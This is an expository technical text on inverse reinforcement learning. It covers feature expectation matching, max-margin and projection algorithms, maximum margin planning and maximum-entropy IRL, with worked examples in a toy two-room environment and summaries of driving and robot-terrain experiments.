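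Because the reward is linear in the features, so is the value of a policy π:

E[w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + γ²w·φ(s₂) + …] = w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of the features. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal values under every reward of this form.

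A near match is nearly as good. Suppose the feature expectations of the learner's policy π lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μE. Then for any allowed weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w, written ‖w‖₂, is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The argument does not require the learner to know w or the expert to be optimal.

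We can describe the two-room building with one feature for each room, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The weights are then R1 and R2, and the feature expectations are the discounted times in the two rooms. The perfect expert has (1, 1), an agent that always takes b has (2, 0), and the noisy expert has (1.1, 0.9). A learner with (1, 1) earns the same as the perfect expert under the reward (0, 1), and also under (1, 0), where both do badly.

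Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantees do not depend on recovering the true reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this as a practical reformulation of IRL, in which it is enough to find a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations.

### The max-margin algorithm

The observer first estimates μE by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories. The algorithm then searches for a match:

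1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, that maximise the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far. This lead is t = max_w min_j w·(μE − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Add that policy's feature expectations to the list and return to step 2.

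Step 2 finds a candidate reward under which the expert beats every policy on the list by a margin of at least t. The required margin is the same for every policy, however closely it resembles the expert's. Because w is bounded in Euclidean length, step 2 is a quadratic programme rather than a linear one.

Finding the weights in step 2 is also the problem that a support vector machine solves. This classifier separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. If the observer labels the expert's feature expectations +1 and those of the listed policies −1, the weights are the unit vector perpendicular to the separating boundary. Standard support vector machine software can therefore do this step.

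Suppose the first policy in the two-room building is "always b". The expert's feature expectations minus this policy's are (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). The best weights point in the same direction, so they are (−0.707, 0.707), and the margin is 1.414. The best policy for this reward is "always a", whose feature expectations are (1, 1). These match the expert's, so the next margin is 0 and the algorithm stops.

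The algorithm ends with a list of policies. For any allowed reward, at least one of them scores within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the reward. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or solve a second quadratic programme to find the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to μE. In the second case, the learner picks one policy at random at the start, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout. Such a mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, by Carathéodory's theorem.

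Matching the noisy expert's feature expectations requires a mixture of policies. As before, the expert scores higher than "always b" but lower than "always a" if room 2 has the larger weight, and the reverse if room 1 does. No weights make the expert score higher than both, so the algorithm stops once both policies are on the list. Choosing "always a" with probability 0.9 and "always b" with probability 0.1 gives 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 0) = (1.1, 0.9), which matches the expert exactly.

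### What becomes of the reward

The weights that the algorithm tries don't reliably show what the expert wants. In the two-room building they penalise room 1, as Ng and Russell's answer did, even if the true reward is (0, 1). In this case, that happens because every policy's feature expectations add up to 2, so the difference between any two of them adds up to zero, and so do the first weights. If the first policy is "always a", the margin is 0 for every w, and the algorithm stops with the right policy but no information about the reward.

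For the noisy expert, the last set of weights gives both rooms the same reward. This is the same implausible result that came earlier from assuming the expert was perfectly optimal, but the learner's policy still matches the expert's feature expectations.

With the third room added, even the direction of the preference depends on the first policy. The perfect expert's feature expectations are now (1, 1, 0). If the first policy is "always b", the weights are (−0.707, 0.707, 0), and room 1 looks like the worst room. If it is "always c", the weights are (0, 0.707, −0.707), and room 3 looks like the worst. Both runs end after one guess with a perfect match. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) calls weights of this kind a "witness" because they describe the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the expert.

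*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes apprenticeship learning and IRL as a game between a player who picks the policy and one who picks the weights. Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy that does nearly as well as the expert for all weights, while IRL seeks weights for which the expert does nearly as well as every policy. If the observer knows μE exactly, w = 0 solves the IRL problem, so the degenerate solution is still possible when the goal is to recover the reward.

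Without the reward, an observer can fail to find the right behavior when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng motivate their approach by the field's view of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. After the electrician swaps the wiring, the learned policy fails just as a cloned one does. The observer could instead keep the target (1, 1) and look for a new policy that meets it, which here would correctly be "always b". But meeting the target is the wrong goal if the wiring stays the same and the agent starts in room 2. To collect (1, 1) from there, the agent must move to room 1 after the first step and stay. It then earns 1 under the true reward (0, 1), when it could have earned 2 by staying in room 2.

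### The projection method and the bounds

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic programme during the search. It keeps a single point m, initially μ⁽⁰⁾, and uses μE − m as the weights. After finding the best policy for these weights, it draws a line from m to that policy's feature expectations and moves m to the point on the line closest to μE. It repeats these steps until m is within ε of μE. For the noisy expert, the line runs from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and the closest point is nine tenths of the way along it, at (1.1, 0.9).

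Both versions stop after a number of iterations of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

To reach the expert's performance within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, where m now stands for their number. Neither bound contains the number of states, so a large environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one if a few features describe the reward. Halving ε, on the other hand, quadruples the number of trajectories.

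Zahavy and colleagues later identified the projection method as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures of policies. Its corners come from the deterministic policies, and there can be as many of these as the number of actions raised to the number of states. Frank–Wolfe avoids listing them by finding the best policy for one reward at a time. Applying known results for the algorithm removed the logarithm from the iteration bound. Adding "away steps", which take weight off unhelpful policies, made the number of iterations grow only with log(1/ε). Zahavy and colleagues found that this version also converged faster on a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulator.

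### Features that miss something

The guarantee relies on the features including everything the expert cares about. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most E in any state, the remainder can change the value of a policy by up to E/(1 − γ). Two policies with matching feature expectations can then differ in value by up to 2E/(1 − γ), which is 200E when γ = 0.99. Abbeel and Ng call this a "graceful degradation", which is fair if E is small and the agent does not look far ahead.

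In the earlier two-room building with a single feature that is 1 in both rooms, every policy has a feature expectation of 2 and therefore matches the expert. A weight of 0.5 brings the feature closest to the true reward (0, 1), but leaves a remainder of 0.5, which allows a loss of up to 2. A learner that settles on "always b" earns 0, while the expert earns 1.

The observer cannot detect this from the match, because the match is perfect. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* studies learners whose features differ from the expert's and defines a "teaching risk", which measures how bad a policy that looks optimal to the learner can be.

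One remedy is to use more features. Separate features for all state-action pairs can express any reward on states and actions, but k is then the number of pairs, and the bounds grow with k. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* instead learns the features together with the policy, on the grounds that nobody can generally ensure a rich enough set without privileged information.

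### The grid world and the driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 × 128 squares, with the same four moves and 30% failure rate as Ng and Russell's small grid. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 × 16 squares, with one indicator feature for each region. Each region had a 10% chance of receiving a positive reward, and the discount factor was 0.99. When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the two versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds over 30 iterations, though the projection method was slightly faster.

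Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared their method with three ways of copying the expert directly. The first repeated the expert's action in any square where the recordings included one and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used the same rule for all squares in a region, based on how often the expert chose each action there. Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, while the first copying method needed far more. The two regional rules never reached that level, because one rule per region is too crude. A reward per region is less restrictive, since a planner can use it to work out different actions for different squares.

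This result is much better than the theory guarantees. For an error of 1, where the largest possible value is 100, and a confidence of 95%, the sample bound requires about ten million trajectories. However, the experiment favoured the method, because the true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features and the score was the value of the best policy in the returned set, which someone without the true reward could not have identified.

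The second experiment used a simulated motorway. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into one of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's lateral position, and the other ten described its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, giving 1,200 samples. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection.

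| Style | Collisions: demonstrated | Collisions: learned | Right lane: demonstrated | Right lane: learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
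| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The five position features add up to 1, so their entries can be read as shares of driving time. The learned policies reproduced each style recognisably, though not in every detail. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, against 32% for the learned policy. The experiment had no true reward to compare with, so it could only show imitation. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", although their theory does not guarantee this. The last row, for example, has a small positive weight on collisions, even though that driver was supposed to be indifferent to other cars.

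### Different policies with the same expectations

Matching leaves the policy ambiguous as well as the reward. Suppose an expert in the two-room building has feature expectations (1.5, 0.5). One matching policy is to toss a fair coin once, at the start, and then always take a or always take b. Its feature expectations are 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5). Another is to toss the coin at every step. The agent then spends the first step in room 1 and is equally likely to be in either room at each later step. The later steps have a total weight of 1, so the feature expectations are again (1.5, 0.5).

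The two agents behave very differently. The agent that tossed once never changes rooms after its first move, while the other has only a 1 in 512 chance of spending ten steps in a row in the same room.

Many other policies also match. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any one-off mixture has an equivalent stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In each state, this policy takes each action as often as the mixture does on average, counting discounted visits. The stationary equivalent of the single toss takes action a with probability 1/3 in room 1 and always in room 2. More generally, an agent that leaves room 1 with probability p, for any p between 1/3 and 2/3, matches if it leaves room 2 with probability 3p − 1. A deterministic agent that takes action a once and then b forever also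 has the feature expectations (1.5, 0.5).

All these agents have the same expected reward, 1.5 × R1 + 0.5 × R2, so the choice between them does not matter for Abbeel and Ng's purpose. It does matter for predicting the expert's next move, or if the expert also cares about something outside the features, such as the effort of changing rooms. Adding a feature for each move would distinguish the two coin-tossers, but not the single toss from its stationary equivalent, because each move has the same expected discounted count in the last two cases.

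The agents also differ in how much their rewards vary. Under (0, 1), the single toss earns a total of either 0 or 1, tossing at every step can earn anything in between, and taking action a once earns exactly 0.5. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) therefore aims to match the whole distribution of the total reward. Its variant for unknown linear rewards lets the learner choose actions based on the features it has collected so far.

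*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes a procedure that takes any target vector and either computes a matching policy, which randomises step by step, or shows that none exists. It does not determine which policy to prefer when several match. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Abbeel and Ng for offering no way to choose among matching policies, and propose entropy as the rule.

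### Beating the expert with signed features

A match also ties the learner to the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's learner does almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly". They assume in addition that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the observer must know for each feature that more of it is never worse. The learner then maximises its lead over the expert under the least favourable weights:

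v* = max_π min_w [w·μ(π) − w·μE].

This lead is never negative, and it is positive if some policy collects more of every feature than the expert. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert. It needs a number of iterations proportional to log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

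Suppose the only feature in the two-room building is presence in room 2. The noisy expert collects 0.9 and "always a" collects 1, so the learner takes action a every time and beats the expert by 0.1. But it would have chosen the same policy without any demonstrations, since the assumption already implies that room 2 is better. With one feature for each room, no policy can collect more of both than the expert does, and v* is 0. An observer who does not know the signs can add a negated copy of every feature, but this also forces v* to 0 and reduces the method to plain imitation.

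Syed and Schapire's driving experiment shows the same pattern. Their bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The projection method reproduced its speed, collisions and departures, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. The new algorithm did the same without an expert, so the improvement came from the signs of the features. When the expert drove fast and hit 1.1 cars per second, the new algorithm also drove fast but hit only 0.5 per second.

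Syed and colleagues later reformulated the problem as a single linear programme over discounted visits to state-action pairs. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear programme took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of the earlier algorithm took 308 seconds. With poor experts, however, it improved on the expert less than the earlier algorithm did. When the true weights were drawn at random, an expert that considered only speed scored 8.25 on average, the linear programme 8.84 and the earlier algorithm 9.83. Both algorithms have the same guarantee, but Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear programme doesn't select well among policies when several are better than the expert's.

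## Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng required the expert to beat every alternative policy by the same margin. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) made the margin larger the more an alternative policy differed from the expert's behaviour. They also had a different goal, which was for a planner to reproduce the expert's choices on new maps. They called their method "agnostic" about whether the expert has a reward function.

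Ratliff and colleagues applied maximum margin planning to outdoor robots. The robot's perception software computes terrain features such as slope and vegetation, and its planner finds the path with the lowest total cost across a map of costs, which are negative rewards. Engineers usually wrote by hand the rule that turns features into costs, then watched the robot and adjusted the rule. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the rule from example paths instead.

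### A margin that grows with the loss

"Maximum Margin Planning" treats learning from demonstrations as structured prediction, a kind of machine learning in which the answer is a whole object with connected parts, such as a route, rather than a single label. Here the input is a map with features and the answer is a policy. The training data are n demonstrations, which can come from different maps with different starts and goals. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, and the same list of weights w must work for all the demonstrations.

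For each demonstration, the designer chooses a loss function, which puts a charge of zero or more on each action in each state. The loss Lᵢ(π) of a policy π is the expected total of these charges. On a route map, a natural choice is to charge for every square the planner visits and the expert did not. Writing μᵢ(π) for the policy's feature expectations on map i and μᵢᴱ for the expert's, the quadratic programme is

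minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ

subject to w·μᵢᴱ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every policy π and every demonstration i.

Without the slack variables ζᵢ, the constraints would require the expert to outscore each alternative by at least that alternative's loss. The ζᵢ allow violations, with a penalty set by C. The βᵢ can correct for differences in demonstration length, and a variant of the programme squares the slack.

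Keeping the norm ‖w‖ small serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's bound Rmax. Without this restriction, scaling up the weights could turn any tiny lead into the required margin. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell therefore look for the smallest weights that meet the constraints in *Learning to Search*, a later and longer account of the method.

There are too many policies to list, but only the one with the largest right-hand side matters. Its score is the optimal value of an MDP whose reward is the current reward plus the charges. Ratliff and colleagues replaced the list of policies with Bellman inequalities for that MDP, one for each state and action, so the programme's size grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations.

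In the two-room building, let the charge be 0.5 for each choice of b. "Always b" then has a loss of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. The perfect expert collects R1 + R2 and "always b" collects 2 × R1, so the constraint is

R1 + R2 ≥ 2 × R1 + 1, or R2 − R1 ≥ 1.

Every other policy gives the same inequality, because an agent that chooses b less often has a smaller loss and spends less time in room 1 in the same proportion. The smallest weights that satisfy the constraint are (−0.5, 0.5). If the charge is 1 instead of 0.5, they are (−1, 1). The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the size of the reward comes from the unit of the loss.

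### The hinge form and the subgradient algorithm

At the solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as the worst violation, because any more would cost something for nothing. Ratliff and colleagues could therefore remove the constraints and write a single function to minimise, here with unsquared slack:

c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ { max_π [w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢᴱ } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is the hinge form used in support vector machines. The constant λ has the opposite effect to C there, since a larger λ penalizes violations less relative to large weights.

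The expression in braces is also an upper bound on the learner's loss. Let π* be the policy the planner returns for the reward w·φ. The maximum is at least w·μᵢ(π*) + Lᵢ(π*), and w·μᵢ(π*) is at least w·μᵢᴱ because π* is optimal, so subtracting w·μᵢᴱ from the maximum leaves at least Lᵢ(π*). Making the violations small therefore keeps the planner close to the demonstrations, as measured by the chosen loss.

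The function is convex but has kinks where the best policy changes, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. Ratliff and colleagues used the subgradient method, which follows any valid slope at a kink. With every βᵢ equal to 1, it runs as follows:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. On each map, add the charges to the current reward and run the planner on the sum. Call the resulting policy πᵢ.
3. Replace w with w − α[(1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ(πᵢ) − μᵢᴱ) + λw], where α is the step size.
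4. If the weights have to meet extra conditions, move w back to a point that meets them.
5. Return to step 2.

Adding the charges makes wrong moves more attractive during training than they will be afterwards. In the two-room building, the first reward is zero, so only the charges count and the planner returns "always b". Its feature expectations minus the expert's are (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). With α = 0.1, the new weights are (−0.1, 0.1). "Always a" is already optimal for this reward, but with 0.5 added for each b, the planner still chooses b. After about five steps, the weights are near (−0.5, 0.5), where a and b tie, and they then stay close to that point. In general, a fixed step size quickly brings the weights into a region around the minimum, while a step size that shrinks as 1/t brings them to the minimum itself, but more slowly.

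Any fast planner works, such as A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. This was the practical advance, because a general quadratic-programming solver often ran out of memory on large maps.

The algorithm can also learn one map at a time, receiving the expert's route only after it has planned its own. If some weights w* satisfy all the constraints and the features are bounded by 1, its total loss over n maps is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per map shrinks towards zero as n grows. The bound does not depend on map size. According to Ratliff and colleagues, it would be much weaker, and would grow with the map, if every wrong path had the same loss. I find this argument about planning errors the best one for scaling the margin.

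### What the method adds to the demonstrations

The zero reward, which troubled Ng and Russell, violates these constraints whenever some alternative has a positive loss. But many rewards satisfy them, and which one the programme selects depends on several choices by the designer. The table gives the programme's solution for the perfect expert in the two-room building when one of these choices changes at a time, with λ too small to affect the result.

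| Designer's choice | Inferred reward (R1, R2) |
|---|---|
| Charge of 0.5 for b, one feature per room, no further conditions | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Charge of 1 for b | (−1, 1) |
| Room 2's feature recorded as 10 instead of 1 | (−0.01, 0.99) |
| No reward may be positive | (−1, 0) |
| Prior guess of (0, 1) in place of zero | (0, 1) |

The first answer splits the difference equally between the rooms because two small weights have a smaller L2 norm than one large one. The norm also makes the answer depend on the units of the features, as the third row shows. A weight of about 0.1 on the enlarged feature produces a reward of nearly 1, so the programme needs very little weight on room 1. *Learning to Search* acknowledges this sensitivity to scale as a common problem of margin methods.

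The fourth row is there because A* needs strictly positive costs, so every reward must be negative, if only slightly. Other conditions express knowledge of the task, such as requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. A designer can also increase the penalty on moves known to be bad, or penalise the distance of w from a prior guess instead of from zero. If the guess already meets the constraints, the programme returns it unchanged, as in the last row.

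Ratliff and colleagues recommend these devices as ways to pass expert knowledge to the learner, which is sensible on a robot project. But the inferred reward then reflects the designer's settings as well as the expert's behavior.

### An expert who makes mistakes

For the noisy expert, with feature expectations (1.1, 0.9), the programme without slack has no solution. "Always a" has a loss of 0, and the expert has to do at least as well:

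1.1 × R1 + 0.9 × R2 ≥ R1 + R2, so R2 − R1 ≤ 0.

"Always b" has a loss of 1, and the expert has to beat it by that much:

1.1 × R1 + 0.9 × R2 ≥ 2 × R1 + 1, so R2 − R1 ≥ 1.11.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues' main criticism of maximum margin planning was that it has "significant drawbacks" when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. They wrote that this happens often, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something the expert responds to.

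The 2006 programme already has slack variables, so it always has a solution. The noisy expert falls short of the required lead over "always b" by 1 − 0.9d, and over "always a" by 0.1d, where d = R2 − R1. The slack has to cover the larger shortfall, which is smallest at d = 1, where both equal 0.1. For any λ up to 1.8, the programme returns (−0.5, 0.5), the same reward as for the perfect expert. The slack of 0.1 is the amount by which "always a" outscores the noisy expert under this reward.

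The reply is therefore partly right. The programme treats the expert's choices of b as mistakes and returns a reward whose optimal policy avoids them, which is what a robot designer would want. But in this calculation the designer had already marked b as the mistake by putting the charge on it. If the expert instead takes b 90% of the time, the programme still returns (−0.5, 0.5) with the same charge and a λ of at most 0.2. That reward favours room 2, even though the expert spends nearly all its time in room 1.

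A fairer test takes the charges from the recording. Each choice in this building only determines the next room, so we can treat the choices one at a time and charge 0.5 for whichever action the expert did not take. Weighted by the discount, the expected slack is

0.9 × max(0, 1 − d) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + d).

This is again smallest at d = 1, and the reward is again (−0.5, 0.5). For an expert who takes b 90% of the time, the method now correctly gives (0.5, −0.5). But an expert who takes a only 60% of the time also gets (−0.5, 0.5), provided that λ is at most 0.4. The method favours whichever action the expert takes more often. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) covers the general case of two options, in which minimising the margin loss identifies the more probable one. How much more probable it is affects the reward only if λ is large enough to shrink the weights, and then the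 size of the reward also depends on λ.

With three options, the programme can fail to favour the expert's most frequent choice. Suppose we add the third room and action c, and the expert takes a 40% of the time and b and c 30% each. Raising R2 slightly above the other rewards reduces the slack on 40% of the choices and increases it by the same amount on the other 60%. Raising or lowering the other rewards doesn't help either. The programme returns a reward of zero for all three rooms.

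Ratliff and colleagues met a related problem on real terrain. *Learning to Search* reports that slack absorbs small errors, but that people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary, and that many examples are bad enough to harm the result. In one illustration, a person's path across uniform grass makes a very wide detour around some obstacles. Every square of grass has the same features and therefore the same cost, so a more direct path always has a lower total cost. The algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass, but this can never make the detour optimal. The low cost of grass then prevents the planner from reproducing a second example that it could otherwise have reproduced.

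*Learning to Search* gives two remedies. One rescales the visit counts of the example and the planned path before comparing them, so that a path's length alone no longer drives down the cost. The other requires only that some path within a corridor around the example have the lowest cost. This makes the objective non-convex, but the local minima were satisfactory in practice when there were more than a few examples. The designer also has to choose the corridor's width, and can tune it on held-out paths.

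Neither remedy makes the method model how often the expert errs. The method can predict a route but cannot assign it a probability, as Ziebart and colleagues noted when they used it as a baseline for predicting taxi routes. Their criticism is correct that the method discards information, because frequencies of 60% and 90% lead to the same reward, but it is too strong if it means that the method fails whenever the expert is imperfect.

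A similar two-stage design has appeared in inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field that infers the costs behind observed decisions. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) selects the "incenter" of the set of consistent cost vectors, roughly the direction deepest inside the set, and relaxes this rule into a loss function when the data are inconsistent. For the perfect expert in two rooms, the deepest direction in the half-plane is (−1, 1), which maximum margin planning also picks.

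### Routes from satellite images and laser scans

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into small cells, where the planner could move from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. The first experiment used features from a single satellite image, sorted into five colour classes, together with blurred versions that carried information about nearby cells. They trained the learner on one example path at a time. After training on a path that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a separate region of the map, and after training on a path that kept to the trees, it kept to the trees there. Both runs used the same features, so the difference in the learned costs came from the demonstrations.

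The second experiment used laser scans from a helicopter, with features such as elevation, reflectance and local shape. In regions held out from training, the planned paths often matched the expert's closely. Where they differed, the planned paths still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two alternatives did worse than maximum margin planning. The first was a classifier that predicted the next move directly from local features and the distance and direction of the goal. It was right 70–85% of the time, yet its paths matched the examples poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time. In the second, a trainer labelled regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression extended the labels to the whole map. The resulting costs looked reasonable, but the planned paths were again significantly worse, even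 though the trainer had seen the costs that maximum margin planning found.

The results consist mostly of pictures and one graph of held-out loss, so they don't support fine comparisons. They are good evidence for Ratliff and colleagues' claim that a planner can learn to imitate routes in new places. As in Abbeel and Ng's driving test, there was no true reward to check the costs against.

### Boosting and the choice of features

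Maximum margin planning assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, call this "arguably the most restrictive assumption" of the framework. Their extension, MMPBoost, builds new features during training. It fits the weights and runs the planner with the charges added. It then labels the feature values along the planned path +1 and those along the expert's path −1, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output on every cell becomes a new feature, which tends to raise the cost of the planned path and lower the cost of the expert's. These steps then repeat with the new feature included.

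Both methods first received a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The best cost function the linear method could find was nearly uniform, so its planner went almost straight to the goal. MMPBoost matched the human paths well on a held-out image, and the first feature it added mostly detected roads. It also beat the linear method when that method had additional features hand-made for this imagery.

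In a second test, MMPBoost learned to avoid obstacles from 301 short stretches of path that a robot took under an experienced operator's control. After a few rounds, its average loss was lower than that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests, though it started from those engineers' features. In the third test, the "expert" was a slow but accurate program for planning a walking robot's footsteps. MMPBoost learned costs for a simpler planner that could guide the slow one. On a two-legged robot, with guidance at its normal strength, the search examined on average 20 times fewer possibilities than with a hand-made guide.

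MMPBoost loosens the restriction on the reward but doesn't remove it. The cost can be a nonlinear function of the original features, within limits set by the kind of classifier and the number of rounds. Two places whose original features are identical still get the same cost.

Having many features to choose from also causes trouble. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested both methods on a simulated motorway with many irrelevant features. MMPBoost mispredicted 27.2% of a law-abiding driver's actions, the linear method 27.0% and the paper's own method 22.9%. Under both margin methods, the simulated driver soon slowed to the lowest speed, unlike the expert. Starting MMPBoost from a single relevant feature, speed, reduced its errors to 24.1%, but the driver then sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. The comparison comes from a paper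 proposing a rival method, and the test problem called for selecting features. The paper gives a plausible reason for the result, that MMPBoost's classifiers are trained on only two paths at a time, the expert's and the planner's.

*Learning to Search* later replaced MMPBoost with a simpler procedure that learns the logarithm of the cost, so costs are always positive and can differ by large factors. Even when the log-cost was a weighted sum of features, the procedure learned within six iterations to imitate the expert from blurred greyscale images, where the linear method again planned almost straight lines. Both methods used the same features, so at least part of the original restriction came from making the cost itself a weighted sum.

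## Maximum entropy with linear features

Maximum margin planning infers the same reward from an expert who takes action a 60% of the time as from one who takes it 90% of the time. Using these frequencies requires a model that gives a probability to everything the expert might do. Ziebart and colleagues built such a model in 2008. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations, and among the behaviours that match, they chose the one with the highest entropy.

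### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a distribution P over outcomes x, it is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has 0.

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for choosing a distribution when we know only some of its averages. We should take the distribution with the highest entropy among those with the same averages, because any other choice would add assumptions that the averages don't support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification based on a game. An opponent picks the true distribution from those with the right averages, and a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the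 probability they gave to the actual outcome. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case expected penalty.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to paths, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The known averages are the expert's feature expectations.

### From matched features to exponential weights

Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, so that the agent's actions settle which path it takes. Let f(τ) be the feature totals along a path τ, and let μE be the expert's average totals, as before. The problem is to

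maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = μE and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the features, one for each, and κ the multiplier for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + κ = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

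The partition function Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal values of θ·f(τ) are equally probable, and each extra unit of θ·f(τ) multiplies a path's probability by e ≈ 2.7.

The derivation starts from a problem with no reward, and the weights θ appear only as multipliers that enforce the feature match. But θ·f(τ) has the form of a total reward that is linear in the features, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret θ as the expert's reward weights. This interpretation assumes that the expert chooses paths with probabilities weighted by the exponential of their reward. The guarantee that a policy matching the expert's features earns as much reward as the expert doesn't require this assumption.

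### Fitting the weights

The formula gives the shape of the distribution, and the observer still has to find weights that produce the match. This turns out to be the same problem as maximum likelihood, in which one chooses the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is

L(θ) = θ·μE − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is

μE − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

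the expert's counts minus the model's counts. If the expert spends more time on main roads than the model predicts, the weight on main roads goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when the counts match. L is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a local peak.

Listing every path to compute the model's counts is infeasible, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the counts with two passes through the states.

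1. Backward pass: set Z(s) = 1 for every state. Then, for a fixed large number of rounds, compute Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) for every action, and replace Z(s) with the sum of Z(s, a) over the actions. Z(s) thereby adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths from s.
2. Action probabilities: divide Z(s, a) by Z(s).
3. Forward pass: start from the initial state and use these action probabilities to compute the chance of being in each state at each later step.
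4. Add up the chances over all steps to get the expected number of visits to each state, and multiply by the state's features.

Each gradient step requires a new run of both passes with the current weights.

### The two rooms with a discount

Ziebart and colleagues summed rewards along a path without a discount, whereas the two-room example has γ = 0.5. Simply putting the discounted total into the exponential formula has the odd effect of making later choices more random, because later rewards count for less. With the reward (0, 4.394), the agent would take a with probability 90% at the first step, 75% at the second and 63% at the third.

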